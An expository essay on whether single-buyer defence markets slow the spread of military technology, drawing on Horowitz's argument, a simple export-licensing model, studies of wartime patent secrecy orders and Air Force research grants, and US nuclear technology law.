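# Single-buyer defence markets and the spread of military technology

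## The claim that single-buyer markets slow the spread of weapons technology

A monopsony is a market with one buyer, or with one buyer so dominant that sellers depend on it. The economist Joan Robinson introduced the word in 1933, and economists mostly apply it to employers, such as a mine that offers the only jobs in a remote town. Defence is another common example, because a company that designs a fighter aircraft, a submarine or a ballistic missile usually has only one possible customer at home, the national government. *Monopsony* (1973), a study by the American industry's trade body, the Aerospace Industries Association, listed the lack of a commercial market for most of its members' products among the industry's basic features.

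Diffusion is the spread of a technology to users or makers beyond those who first had it. A common argument is that single-buyer markets slow the diffusion of military technology because no firm profits from selling it abroad or publishing it. By the same argument, artificial intelligence spreads fast because firms with many customers distribute it widely.

Technology can spread by sale, publication, imitation, theft or the movement of people, and what spreads depends on the channel. An air force that buys a foreign fighter gains access to the aircraft but not the know-how to make one, much of which is tacit, meaning that the people and organisations who have it find it hard to write down. *Arms export controls and the proliferation of military technology* describes how countries that cannot buy the weapons they want have a reason to invest in making them, so a ban on sales may limit access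 while speeding the spread of know-how.

### How a weapons programme works

According to IDA, a non-profit institute that studies defence questions for the US government, two firms typically compete for a contract to develop a weapon in the American system. The work produces a detailed design, which then goes into series production, sometimes for as long as 20 years. *Strengthening the United States' Defense Industrial Base* (2026), a chapter of the White House's annual Economic Report of the President, puts the expected average time from the start of a major programme to its first usable capability at about 12 years.

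Few firms would finance such a project themselves, because of what economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a company spends a billion dollars on a design and a factory that suit only one customer. The customer can then demand a lower price or threaten to walk away, and the company has nowhere else to sell the product. A company that foresees this will not invest. The government avoids the problem by paying for development itself, often through cost-based contracts that reimburse the contractor's allowable costs and add a fee. The contractor then risks little of its own capital, so it has little investment to recover by finding more customers.

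Under American procurement rules, the government also gains rights to technology it pays to develop. It may generally use, copy and share technical data that a contractor produced entirely at public expense. The contractor usually keeps title to patents from this work but must give the government a free licence to use them.

Governments also restrict disclosure and exports. Employees need security clearances to see classified work, and they may not publish it. An inventor who applies for a patent on something sensitive may receive a secrecy order, which forbids disclosure and withholds the patent, even if the government did not fund the work. A firm needs a government export licence to sell controlled products or share controlled knowledge abroad. If a sale goes ahead, the government may add a recoupment charge to recover part of its development spending.

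The buyer of a major weapon has four roles. It funds development, owns rights in the results, regulates who else may have them, and is the only customer at home. A government can have some of these roles without the others. It can license exports of a machine that it neither funded nor buys, and it can fund university research while leaving the researchers free to publish. A weapons programme usually combines all four roles, so it is hard to tell from weapons alone which one slows the spread.

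### Horowitz's argument

The main scholarly statement of the argument appears in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz. He wrote that technologies with only military purposes tend to spread more slowly than those whose development is driven by commercial incentives.

His military example is stealth, the design of aircraft and other systems to be hard to detect by radar. Few countries can imitate stealth because it has no civilian use, is expensive per unit and is very complex. A would-be copier cannot buy the parts on the open market, and some of the knowledge is classified, so it has to rely on espionage or work backwards from what outsiders can observe.

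Horowitz uses railways as his commercial example. In the nineteenth century they let armies mass and move troops faster than ever before, but merchants also wanted them for shipping goods, and that demand helped build dense networks around the world. No country could keep a lasting lead in railways. In such cases, Horowitz writes, companies spread the technology themselves, and the prospect of profit leads companies in other countries to copy it quickly. A government that wants the technology can then turn to its own firms.

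Horowitz's later essay *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power* gave two reasons why military-only technology spreads slowly. Few actors are interested in it, which also limits the money available for it, and governments keep it secret. Secrecy is a prohibition, which is quite different from a shortage of demand.

He contrasts military and commercial purposes, and the argument about single-buyer markets needs further steps. The government pays for development, so the firm has no investment to recover. The product has no civilian customers, so foreign governments are the only other possible buyers. The home government controls sales to them and classifies the results. Little of the technology therefore spreads through sale or publication. It has to spread through imitation, theft or the movement of people, which are slower and less certain.

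Comparing stealth with railways is a weak test of this chain, because they differ in cost, complexity, secrecy and the century in which they appeared, as well as in the number of buyers. Horowitz himself calls stealth "an outlier" that has proved uniquely hard to copy compared with other military technologies of the past few hundred years, so generalising from it means relying on the most favourable case available.

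Under Horowitz's broader adoption-capacity theory, how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. The financial demands depend partly on the cost per unit and whether the underlying technology is commercial or exclusively military. The organisational demands depend partly on how much the innovation disrupts a force's idea of its main task or the standing of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

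A country can have both access to a technology and the know-how, and still lag in putting it to military use because of how its forces are organised. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw it as a base for aircraft that would spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in the battleship, used carriers to launch air strikes. The Soviet Union later tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. Similarly, every European country had railways, rifles and the telegraph by the mid-nineteenth century, but Prussia was the first to combine them to project power rapidly.

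Horowitz set out two scenarios for AI. In the first, the algorithms that militaries need closely resemble civilian ones. Companies in many countries develop them, and some publish their work or release their tools, as Google did with its TensorFlow software in 2015, so a military that moves first soon loses its lead. He compared this scenario to the competition in steel, chemicals and electricity in the late nineteenth century. In the second, the most important military uses have no civilian counterpart, which might be true of software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed. Such systems would also need protection against hacking and electronic warfare, and only rich states could follow if training them took enormous computing power.

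He did not choose between the two in 2018, though in his later essay he leaned towards fast spread for most applications. The way AI is funded is consistent with that view. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, observed that commercial industry pays for most AI development and aims it at civilian uses, in contrast to earlier military technologies that grew out of federal money and security needs.

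### Unwilling or forbidden

The claim that no firm profits from spreading a weapon could mean that firms don't want to sell or publish the technology, or that they want to but the government forbids it. A small model distinguishes between these two meanings.

Suppose a firm sells *x* weapons abroad and earns a margin *m* on each, after all its costs and any recoupment charge. Its export profit is *m* times *x*, so whenever *m* is above zero, the firm wants to sell as many as foreign customers will take. Government funding for development does not weaken this incentive. If anything, it raises the margin, since the firm has no large investment to earn back.

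The government's sum is different. It gains a recoupment charge *r* on each export. It also saves an amount C(*x*) on its own purchases, because a longer production run spreads fixed costs over more units. Against this it bears a security cost S(*x*): the weapon may end up facing its own forces, or a foreign engineer may learn how it works. Its net gain is

V(*x*) = *r*·*x* + C(*x*) − S(*x*)

and it permits the number of exports that makes V largest. Actual exports are whichever is smaller, the number the firm can sell or the number the government allows.

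Earlier economic models of the arms trade include both the profit from exports and the harm to the seller's security. Levine and Smith (1995), in *The arms trade and arms control*, modelled supplier states that care about both. In *Security Needs, Arms Exports, and the Structure of the Defense Industry*, a producing country's security depends on how many weapons it buys relative to the rest of the world, so the harm grows with each weapon exported. The loss of a secret works differently, because an adversary may need only one aircraft to learn the design.

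Suppose, for illustration, that foreign customers want 100 aircraft. The firm would earn $10 million on each, or $1 billion in all, so it wants to sell all 100. The government would gain $8 million per aircraft, $5 million in recoupment and $3 million in savings, or $800 million in all. If the first export reveals a secret that the government values at $1 billion, and later exports do no further harm, the government refuses every sale. If there is no such secret but the harm rises with the number exported, *x*, so that S(*x*) equals $80,000 times *x* squared, the government does best by allowing 50.

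In the first case, the government and the firm could strike a bargain. A recoupment charge $3 million higher would raise the government's gain to $1.1 billion, more than the secret is worth to it, and still leave the firm $7 million per aircraft. However, the government might not be willing to give up a secret for a fee.

The firm might be unwilling to sell abroad because its margin would be zero or negative. More plausibly, it might face a large fixed cost before its first foreign sale, for redesigning the weapon, removing sensitive parts and finding customers, and expect too few orders to cover it. Defence contractors do have trouble reaching other markets. The White House quotes the Pentagon's admission that its design specifications are often "unnecessarily over-customized", which makes the products less suitable for other customers. Raytheon, a large American contractor, tried commercial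 construction in the 1980s and lost heavily. The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky blamed habits it had formed with a customer forgiving of delays and overruns. But Raytheon's trouble was with civilian work, whereas a foreign air force wants much the same thing as the home air force, and a contractor already knows how to make it.

A firm's behaviour can show whether it is unwilling to export or forbidden to, but sales figures alone cannot, because exports are zero either way. A forbidden firm complains, while an unwilling one does not apply for licences or lobby against export bans, and does not start exporting when a ban is lifted. Issues in Science and Technology's *An Economic Strategy to Control Arms Proliferation* reported that Japanese defence firms, with the trade ministry's support, were campaigning to relax Japan's ban on arms exports, and that shrinking defence budgets had put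 Western European firms under heavy pressure to sell advanced systems outside NATO. More recently, Shyam Sankar (2025), in *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee*, blamed rigid American export rules, along with civil aviation rules, for the loss of the drone market to the Chinese company DJI. Sankar is the technology chief of Palantir, a software company that sells to the Pentagon, and has an interest in looser rules. That interest is itself evidence here, because it shows a supplier that wants more customers than the rules allow.

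Unwillingness better explains why contractors don't publish their designs. A contractor earns nothing directly by publishing a design, and its rivals for the next contract would read it. Secrecy rules also forbid publication, but the firm had little reason to publish anyway. Even so, having a single buyer does not by itself determine how far technology spreads. According to the White House, the main defence contractors' patents were more influential than those of other companies during the Cold War, but other firms' patents now cite them only about half as often, in relative terms, as in 1993. The Pentagon was the dominant buyer in both periods. One thing that changed was the kind of firm it bought from. Companies that served both defence and civilian customers once received roughly two-thirds of its spending on major weapons, and commercial companies now receive 9 percent. The White House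 interprets the fall in citations as a sign of weaker research, which may also be right.

### A firm with civilian customers

A second firm raises its own capital, *K*, to develop a product that thousands of civilian customers might want, at home and abroad. With *n* customers and a margin *m* on each, it recovers its investment only if *m* times *n* is at least *K*. It therefore has to sell widely to stay in business, whereas wide sales were only a bonus for the defence contractor.

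The government's position also changes because it funded nothing. It collects no recoupment charge and holds no rights in the results. It may be one of the firm's many customers, but the firm can survive without it. The security cost S remains, since a hostile army can buy the product too. But the government now has to act to stop a sale, whereas the contractor needs its approval to sell abroad. Blocking a sale also does more economic damage here, because it may leave the firm unable to recover *K*, and investors who see that happen will put less money into the next product.

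A commercial firm's eagerness to sell is the strongest part of the case that having many customers speeds diffusion, but it has limits. The firm wants to spread access to its product, but it has every reason to guard its know-how, because a customer who learns to make the product becomes a competitor. Know-how leaves a commercial firm mainly when rivals imitate the product, staff change employers or researchers publish. The firm's eagerness to sell also matters only while the government doesn't use its regulatory powers. Once exports require a licence, the government's own calculation again determines how many there are, however many customers are waiting.

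### Whether defence is a monopsony

Some specialists object that defence is not a true single-buyer market. There are several versions of this objection, some more relevant to the spread of weapons technology than others.

In the textbook model, a single buyer pushes the price down by buying less than a competitive market would. Acquisition Talk's post *Does the DOD have monopsony power in defense markets?* (2019) quotes a paper in which First Lieutenant David Day denied that the Pentagon can do this. Day conceded that the Pentagon is the only buyer of major systems, but argued that foreign threats and domestic politics largely fix how much it must buy, and that producers need a reward for building that much. There are also few sellers, and when they form teams to bid for a contract they can hide what the work really costs. Day is probably right about prices, but a government can still forbid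 the sale of a fighter to anyone else even if it overpaid for it.

Defence can also be described as many markets rather than one. Driessnack (2025), in *Defense Market(s)*, notes that the armed forces buy in almost every sector of the economy, and that for office software or medical services the Pentagon is one customer among many. Even large contractors have other customers. Boeing, for example, gets 44 percent of its revenue from defence. But the argument about diffusion concerns what Driessnack calls defence-unique goods, such as combat aircraft and the sensors and weapons they carry, and he accepts that the federal government is a monopsony buyer of these goods, with exceptional control.

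A further objection is that the army, navy and air force buy separately. This can matter for innovation. Sankar, who calls the defence market "functionally a monopsony", wants the services to compete with one another as buyers and cites the early ballistic missiles, which all three pursued at once. It matters much less for diffusion, because all three services answer to the same regulator and none can license an export against the government's wishes.

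Allied governments also buy weapons, which is the strongest objection to calling the defence market a monopsony. Jim Rebesco and Anthony Manganiello, who run a company that sells AI software to the Pentagon, respond in *Rethinking the Role of a Systems Integrator for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that allied purchases closely follow American ones, which leaves the market "very close to monopsony". The White House instead argues in a footnote that although American firms can sell abroad, Washington regulates those sales and so is effectively the only source of demand.

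If defence counts as a monopsony because the government controls exports, as in that footnote, then the claim that monopsony slows the spread of weapons is close to the claim that export control slows it. The regulator would be causing the slowdown, and the number of buyers would no longer be a separate cause.

### Exports from single-buyer markets

Whichever label is right, governments buy most major weapons this way and still allow many of them to be exported. *The Case Against a U.S.-Arms Monopoly*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, criticises arms sales because the US government dominates the international market. The US government also promotes exports. The White House reports that recent trade agreements secured promises of larger orders from the European Union and Japan, and that an executive order calls for faster handling of foreign military sales because they strengthen both allies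 and the American arms industry. In the model's terms, *r*·*x* + C(*x*) is larger than S(*x*) for many weapons.

Having a single buyer therefore cannot by itself explain why a technology spreads slowly. The US government buys its fighters from the same few companies under similar contracts, yet it has sold some models to dozens of countries and refused to sell the F-22 to any. The explanation must be something that differs between the aircraft, such as what the government stood to lose by a sale or how much a foreign engineer could learn from the aircraft.

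## Secret patents in the Second World War and Air Force research grants

In a weapons programme, the government is usually funder, owner, regulator and customer at once, but two studies of American policy examine cases where it held only some of these roles. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022), the economist Daniel Gross studied inventions that the government ordered secret during the Second World War, many of them from firms with no government customer. In *Opening up Military Innovation* (2024), Howell, Rathje and colleagues compared Air Force research grants for products that the buyer specified with grants for products that firms proposed themselves. None of the grant projects was secret. Both studies track inventions and firms inside the United States, and neither measures how fast foreign militaries acquired any technology.

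### How a wartime secrecy order worked

A patent normally gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for publishing how the invention works. A secrecy order suspends both the publication and the monopoly. In July 1940, seventeen months before the United States entered the war, Congress revived a First World War power that let the Patent Office keep an invention secret if disclosure might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense".

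The examiner who first read a patent application decided whether it concerned national defence and, if it did, sent it to a special office. The reviewers came from the armed services, the War Production Board, the Petroleum Administration for War and the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran the government's wartime research contracts. Any one of the four could secure a secrecy order by recommending it, but lifting an order required all four to agree and took two to six months. One official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave the order in place.

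The applicant then received a standard letter, and the Patent Office stopped examining the application. From 1941, violators risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison as well as the loss of the patent. Congress also barred inventors from filing abroad without consent. Applicants could not appeal. They could offer the invention to the government, but could seek payment for its use only if a patent was eventually granted.

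The Patent Office issued about 11,200 of these orders, roughly one for every 25 applications. The share was far higher in some fields, reaching 61 percent for radar and 71 percent for cryptography in their peak years. As the war ended, officials agreed to lift the orders all at once, effective 30 November 1945. Fewer than 800 were still in force at the end of the year, most of them on nuclear energy. Gross excluded the patents of the atomic bomb project from his analysis.

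These orders are a good test of restriction because the inventors, by applying for patents, had shown that they were willing to have their inventions published in return for control over who used them. Some of those affected also complained. Vannevar Bush, who directed the research office, noted his contractors' fear that foreign companies would reach the world market before American manufacturers. National Cash Register risked losing its British patent rights because the American order forbade it to pursue its application there.

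### Separating secrecy from importance

Patents that had been under a secrecy order later received more than one and a half times as many citations as the typical patent from the same field and year. Economists often count citations, which are references in later patents to earlier ones on related subjects, to estimate how much later invention followed from a patent. Because officials chose important inventions for secrecy, a simple comparison of citation counts would make it look as if secrecy made inventions more influential.

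Gross avoided this problem by using the mass release. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from the spring of 1945 stayed secret for a few months. He measured the gap in later citations between secret and ordinary patents in the same field and filing year, then compared this gap for early and late filings. If officials applied the same standard throughout the war, a change in the gap reflects the time spent in secrecy. Gross found no sign in the agencies' records that the standard had changed, and the features of a patent that usually predict citations, such as its length, were stable.

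He also had a second comparison group of about 13,000 patents that officials had reviewed for secrecy but not made secret. These were sensitive enough to attract attention, so if something about sensitive inventions had caused the results, the same results should have appeared in this group too.

The records identify 8,475 of the applications that received secrecy orders, about three-quarters of the total, and 6,353 of these had become patents by 1979. The unidentified ones are counted among the ordinary patents in the comparison, which would make the effects of secrecy look smaller than they were.

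### What secrecy did to later invention

Across all patents, Gross found no difference in the chance of ever being cited between patents kept secret for a long time and those kept secret briefly. A difference appears when the sample is split by whether the owner had a contract with the wartime research office.

Among owners without such a contract, secret patents filed in 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely ever to be cited than ordinary patents from the same field and year, though this estimate is only weakly significant. For 1945 filings, the gap was 12.9 points more favourable, a much firmer result, so those secret patents were about 6 points more likely to be cited than ordinary ones. Of all these patents, 86 percent were cited at some point. Patents that officials had reviewed but left public showed no such pattern. Neither did firms' citations to their own earlier patents, which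 is expected because the secrecy order did not hide an invention from the firm that made it.

Secrecy mostly delayed follow-on invention. Patents kept secret briefly were more likely than those kept secret for longer to be cited by inventions filed three or four years later, but the difference then faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on inventions, after which other inventors caught up. The Patent Office began printing citations only in 1947, so his data miss earlier ones. He therefore also traced technical words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. Similarly, words from patents with long secrecy appeared in fewer later titles.

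For research contractors, he found no detectable effect of secrecy on citations. A likely reason is that the orders let applicants ask permission to show an invention to reliable people for development or manufacture, and contractors could use this exception to share work with military suppliers. Having the government as a customer may therefore have made the ban less restrictive. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that dependence on one buyer by itself slows the spread of technology, although contractors may have differed from other firms in other ways.

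### What secrecy did to firms and products

Gross then asked whether firms went back to the fields in which they had received secrecy orders. He compared each firm's patenting in a field before and after the war, according to the share of its wartime applications there that had become secret. Relative to the early 1930s, the chance that a firm patented in a field in 1946–50 fell by 27 percentage points more if all its wartime applications there had become secret than if almost none had. The difference was 30 points in the early 1950s and still 25 points in the late 1950s, more than a decade after the mass release.

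Firms without research contracts account for most of the drop, with a fall of about 40 points in the first five years after the war. Among firms with fewer than 20 patents before 1940, the drop was 67 points. Contractors and large firms showed no significant drop.

This result is harder to interpret than the citations. The firms may have stopped inventing in those fields, or kept inventing but relied on trade secrets instead of patents. Gross favours the first explanation, because large firms reacted least, even though they can switch to trade secrets more easily. An order also removed the prospect of a patent as well as the freedom to publish, so a firm might have left a field because it could no longer earn money there. Either way, the government's restriction made some firms less willing to work on sensitive technology later. A firm that has been forbidden once may not try again, so it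 can become harder over time to distinguish unwilling firms from forbidden ones.

Evidence on sales comes from Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer and the company with the most secrecy orders. Gross searched its product catalogues from 1938, 1944, 1946, 1949 and 1955–56 for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. A typical catalogue included about 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 or 1946 catalogues, but by 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups. Du Pont may have held back its own inventions or been unable to license other people's. Either way, the products appeared after the ban ended, which suggests that Du Pont wanted to sell them. However, this evidence covers only one company in one industry, and customers may have been able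 to buy substitutes.

### Whether the orders kept secrets

The orders were meant to keep technology out of enemy hands, but Gross could test only indirectly whether they did. He took 1,143 new word stems from the titles of patents filed between 1940 and 1945 and tracked their use in the full text of other patents and in books scanned by Google. His plain-language summary of the study gives "radar", "fission" and "penicillin" as examples of such words. Before 1945, writers used words from secret patents no differently from words in ordinary ones. Use of the words from secret patents then jumped, and the difference lasted until at least 1955. Words from patents that officials had reviewed but left public showed no such jump in books.

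The timing of the jump is consistent with the secrecy orders having worked, but they were only one part of wartime security. The government also classified its own research, and much of that became public when the war ended. People would have written a great deal about radar and fission after 1945 even if no private inventor had received an order. The jump is therefore stronger evidence that wartime secrecy as a whole kept new technology out of print than that the orders did. Counting words in print also cannot detect theft by spies.

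### Secrecy orders since 1951

Congress made the power permanent in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. According to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official gazette, the patent commissioner must issue an order whenever the head of an interested agency judges that publication would harm national security. Orders now last one year, but the requesting agency can renew them, and inventors can appeal.

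New orders are much rarer than they were during the war. Gross counts 1,171 between 2005 and 2015 among 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000. But the total in force is large because agencies renew most orders each year. The Federation of American Scientists (2018), a non-profit group that obtains the figures from the patent office, reported 5,792 in force at the end of September 2018, the most in more than two decades. *Your patent sucks*, a video programme on patent law, put the total at 6,543 in fiscal 2025.

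| Fiscal year | Orders in force | New orders | Orders lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5,680 | 121 | 20 |
| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 28 |

The figures in the table come from the Federation of American Scientists (2016) and its report a year later. Most orders cover inventions developed with government support. In 2017, only 39 of the 132 new orders were "John Doe" orders, which cover private inventors' work in which the government has no property interest. There were 18 in fiscal 2025. Today's orders are a poorer test of restriction than the wartime ones because the government has usually paid for some of the work it keeps secret.

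Long secrecy may also leave an invention with little commercial value. When the Federation of American Scientists asked whether any of the inventions released in 2018 had since received a patent, the patent office had no record of one. Secrecy may have destroyed their value, or they may never have had much outside the military.

In 2012 the patent office asked for comments on using secrecy much more widely, to protect inventions that mattered to the economy rather than to defence. Industry and legal groups objected that this would deprive inventors of technical information, stop the sale of some products and discourage research or push it out of the patent system. Officials had raised similar worries in August 1945, when they discussed keeping the wartime power in peacetime.

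### Air Force grants with and without a specified product

Secrecy orders show the effect of restricting inventions that a government did not necessarily want to buy, while the Air Force grants show the effect of a buyer's instructions without secrecy. The grants come from the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which Congress set up in 1982. Eleven federal agencies use it to fund research by small firms. A first award pays for a proof of concept and can lead to a larger one for a prototype. The firm then needs a separate contract from outside the programme to get its technology into military use.

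In a conventional competition, the Air Force describes the product it wants, often in great detail. In one, it sought an electrically conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In May 2018, the Air Force also began running open competitions, in which a firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. Open awards were smaller, about $50,000 for three months' work, compared with $150,000 for nine months in conventional competitions.

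The Air Force picks the better proposals, and better firms would probably have done well anyway, so Howell and colleagues could not measure the effect of an award by comparing all winners with all losers. They used regression discontinuity instead. Three evaluators score each proposal separately for its technology, its team and its commercial potential. The Air Force adds up the scores and funds the highest-scoring proposals first until the money runs out. If it can afford ten awards, the tenth and eleventh proposals are probably almost equally good, but only the tenth wins. A sudden jump in later success between firms just below the line and firms just above it is therefore an effect of the award.

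The method fails if evaluators can raise a favoured applicant's score above the award cutoff. Howell and colleagues found no bunching of applicants just above the cutoff, and winners and losers near it looked similar before the award. Evaluators also disagreed enough that 81 percent of applicants had at least one score that would have put them on the other side of the cutoff.

The main results cover 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme. Howell and colleagues followed them until January 2023. The effects in this table are in percentage points.

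| Later outcome | Average for all applicants | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a conventional award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the programme | 16.6% | +11.4 | −8.6 (not significant) |
| Venture capital | 9.2% | +11.8 | −0.6 (not significant) |
| Any patent | 11.2% | +8.9 | −8.7 (weakly significant) |
| Patent of above-average originality | 3.6% | +7.0 | −1.4 (not significant) |
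| At least two further grants from the programme | 3.1% | −0.7 (no effect) | +9.3 (weakly significant) |

Winning an open award made a firm more likely to sell to the military, raise private money and patent. A conventional award had none of these effects, although it paid three times as much. It only made firms more likely to win further grants, which supports a long-standing complaint in Washington that some firms live on such awards and never sell a product. The estimates are imprecise, and the effect on repeat grants varies with the sample. Among all 21,365 proposals since 2003, a conventional award raised the chance of repeat grants by only 3 percentage points, against an average of 46 percent. The open competitions may also look better on this measure because they were new and firms had had little time to become dependent on them.

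### Whether the specification made the difference

Open competitions attracted different firms. Almost 10 percent of their applicants already had venture capital, compared with 2 percent in conventional competitions, and more came from places like Silicon Valley. The Air Force may simply have found better companies.

Howell and colleagues tested this by adjusting for a firm's age, size and field of technology, which changed the results little. They also looked at 507 firms that had applied to a conventional competition before applying to an open one, and so had not avoided either kind. For these firms, an open award still raised the chance of a later military contract by about 15 percentage points and the chance of a patent by 11. The effect on venture capital was about half as large as in the main results, and was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for other characteristics.

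A third test compared competitions within the conventional programme, where some descriptions are looser than others. Howell and colleagues measured looseness by how much the proposals in a competition differed from one another. Winning reduced the chance of a later patent by about 3 percentage points in the tightly specified competitions and raised it by about 4 in the loosest third. There was no significant difference for venture capital.

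The tests provide good evidence that tight specification discourages patenting, but weaker evidence that it puts off private investors, who may simply prefer the kind of firm that enters open competitions. The likely reason is that a firm in an open competition can propose something it is already developing for private customers, while a firm in a conventional one builds what the Air Force described, which may be of no use to anyone else. Consistent with this, the advantage of open awards was larger among firms outside the aerospace and defence industry.

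The Air Force was the prospective customer in both kinds of competition, so the number of buyers cannot explain the difference between them. They differed in how far the Air Force dictated the product. The study therefore supports a narrower claim than the one about monopsony, namely that a dominant buyer can leave its suppliers with little to sell elsewhere if it orders things that only it wants. In the export model, such orders reduce the number of units that the firm could sell even with permission.

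These outcomes do not directly measure the diffusion of a technology, however. A military contract shows only that the home military adopted something, and a firm that raises venture capital may not have civilian customers. The study's example of success is Anduril, a venture-backed company that makes military hardware and software. Its first government contract was an open award in 2019, and by the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in military contracts. Its investors may have expected more orders from the same buyer. A $50,000 study by a firm with about 20 employees also differs greatly from a fighter programme, where the government has to specify a great deal because nobody else will pay for the aircraft.

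### Citations to military patents

Patents also allow a direct comparison of how military and civilian inventions spread. Most scholars have expected military inventions to spread less. Schmid (2017), in *The Diffusion of Military Technology*, noted that this view rested mainly on case studies and tested it on 17,735 inventions patented between 2006 and 2010. They belonged to the 35 organisations that filed the most military patents, among them Boeing, Raytheon, Thales and the US Navy. Of these, 2,112 were military, including a system for refuelling one drone from another and a radar for a surveillance aircraft.

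Schmid counted how often later patents cited each invention, adjusting for its technical breadth, the number of earlier patents it cited, the number of countries where its owner filed, and the year. Military inventions received about 3 percent fewer citations than civilian ones, well within the margin of error. His figures are consistent with anything from about 11 percent fewer to 6 percent more, so they rule out a large gap. When he excluded the American patents, military inventions received about 10 percent fewer citations, which was still not statistically significant, but there could be a real difference.

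He also tested the idea that firms spread military technology better than government agencies do, because firms have a reason to commercialise it. Patents held by a government agency alone received about 5 percent fewer citations than other military patents, but the difference was again not statistically significant. There were only 421 such patents, so the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a 20 percent shortfall.

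Howell and colleagues seem to contradict this in an appendix on the eight largest American defence contractors and the companies they had absorbed. In 1976, outside firms cited these companies' patents 17 percent more often than the average patent of the same type and year. By 2019, outside firms cited them 60 percent less often than average.

Both findings can be right because the studies measured different things. Howell and colleagues compared contractors with everyone else and left out citations from within the group. Schmid compared military with civilian patents within the same organisations and counted citations from any source, including the inventing firm. If other companies now take less notice of all of large contractors' inventions, including civilian ones, his comparison would not show it.

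Schmid accepted that classification and export controls restrict the spread of knowledge. He suggested that something might offset this effect, perhaps that military money often goes into technologies with very wide uses, such as semiconductors and satellite communications, but he did not test this explanation. A simpler one is that his data contain only published patents. An invention under a secrecy order has no patent for anyone to cite, and contractors never try to patent much of their classified work. His finding that other inventors used military inventions about as much as civilian ones therefore applies only to military inventions that the government had already allowed to become public.

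## Nuclear technology: state-owned weapons and commercially sold reactors and centrifuges

Inventors of atomic weapons could not get patents, while inventors under wartime secrecy orders might still get one later. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the US government the owner of atomic weapons technology as well as its only customer. Governments later kept the weapons but let companies sell reactors and enriched uranium, which created two markets. These markets make a closer comparison than stealth and railways because both rely on the same physics.

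### State ownership under the 1946 Act

An atomic bomb needs fissile material, meaning plutonium or uranium with a high share of the isotope uranium-235, whose atoms split easily enough to sustain a chain reaction. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a new Atomic Energy Commission owned all fissile material in the United States and every plant that could produce enough of it for a weapon within a reasonable time. Companies such as Union Carbide and General Electric ran plants under contract but owned neither the buildings nor the output. It was a crime to make, transfer or acquire an atomic weapon without the Commission's permission.

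Congress also banned patents on inventions useful only for producing fissile material or for atomic weapons. It revoked existing patents of this kind, with compensation. The current statute, as reproduced by the legal database OpenJurist, still bans atomic weapons patents.

The Act's most unusual provision created a category of information called Restricted Data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using that material to generate power, except what the Commission decided was safe to publish. Unlike an ordinary document, which becomes secret when an official classifies it, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out from public sources. In 1979 the government obtained a temporary injunction to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which Howard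 Morland had pieced together from public material. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed much the same information.

A contractor that knew how to build a warhead therefore had nothing it could sell, because it owned no plant or material and had no patent to license. An employee who passed a design abroad to help another country faced up to 20 years in prison, or life imprisonment or death if the aim was to injure the United States. In the export model, the government had set permitted exports at zero, so the number the firm wanted to sell made no difference. Several governments wanted the bomb badly enough to build it themselves, so the lack of exports was not due to a lack of demand.

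Governments could still pass the technology to one another. At first the United States refused to share it even with Britain, whose scientists had worked on the wartime bomb, and Britain developed its own bomb and tested it in 1952. Congress relaxed the ban slightly in *Public Law 235* (1951), which allowed some Restricted Data to be shared with other nations, and in 1958 the United States and Britain agreed to share information on warhead design. From the late 1950s, France secretly helped Israel build a reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium, as the political scientist Nicholas Miller recounts in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017).

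### Publication and espionage in 1945

The US government had published a good deal about the bomb before the Act. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the army released an account of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth Report explained the physics of fission and described the methods used to produce plutonium and enrich uranium, but left out the bomb's design. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted a clear line between what scientists could discuss and what they had to keep secret. Officials also thought that citizens needed some information to judge atomic policy. A Soviet translation soon followed. The report probably helped other countries most by showing which methods had worked, so that they didn't have to try the rest.

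A single buyer that owns a technology can choose to spread it, as the government did when it published the report. It had paid for the research, owned the results and was the only customer. No firm stood to profit from the report, but the government expected a political benefit.

Soviet spies obtained much of what the report left out. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design. Soviet scientists could probably have produced a design of their own, and historians commonly estimate that espionage saved them a year or two. Fuchs acted out of communist conviction rather than for money, so the lack of a commercial market did not stop him.

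### Reactors for export

In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that governments share nuclear technology for peaceful uses, a policy that became known as Atoms for Peace. Congress then rewrote the law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opens with a declaration that atomic energy has peaceful as well as military applications. The Act let companies obtain licences to build, own and export reactors, although the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964.

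The government also kept control over exports. Section 123 of the 1954 Act requires a cooperation agreement with the customer's country, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Reinvigorating Nuclear Energy* explains. The article objects that competing exporters do not subject China to the same scrutiny, so American firms would presumably sell more there if Washington let them.

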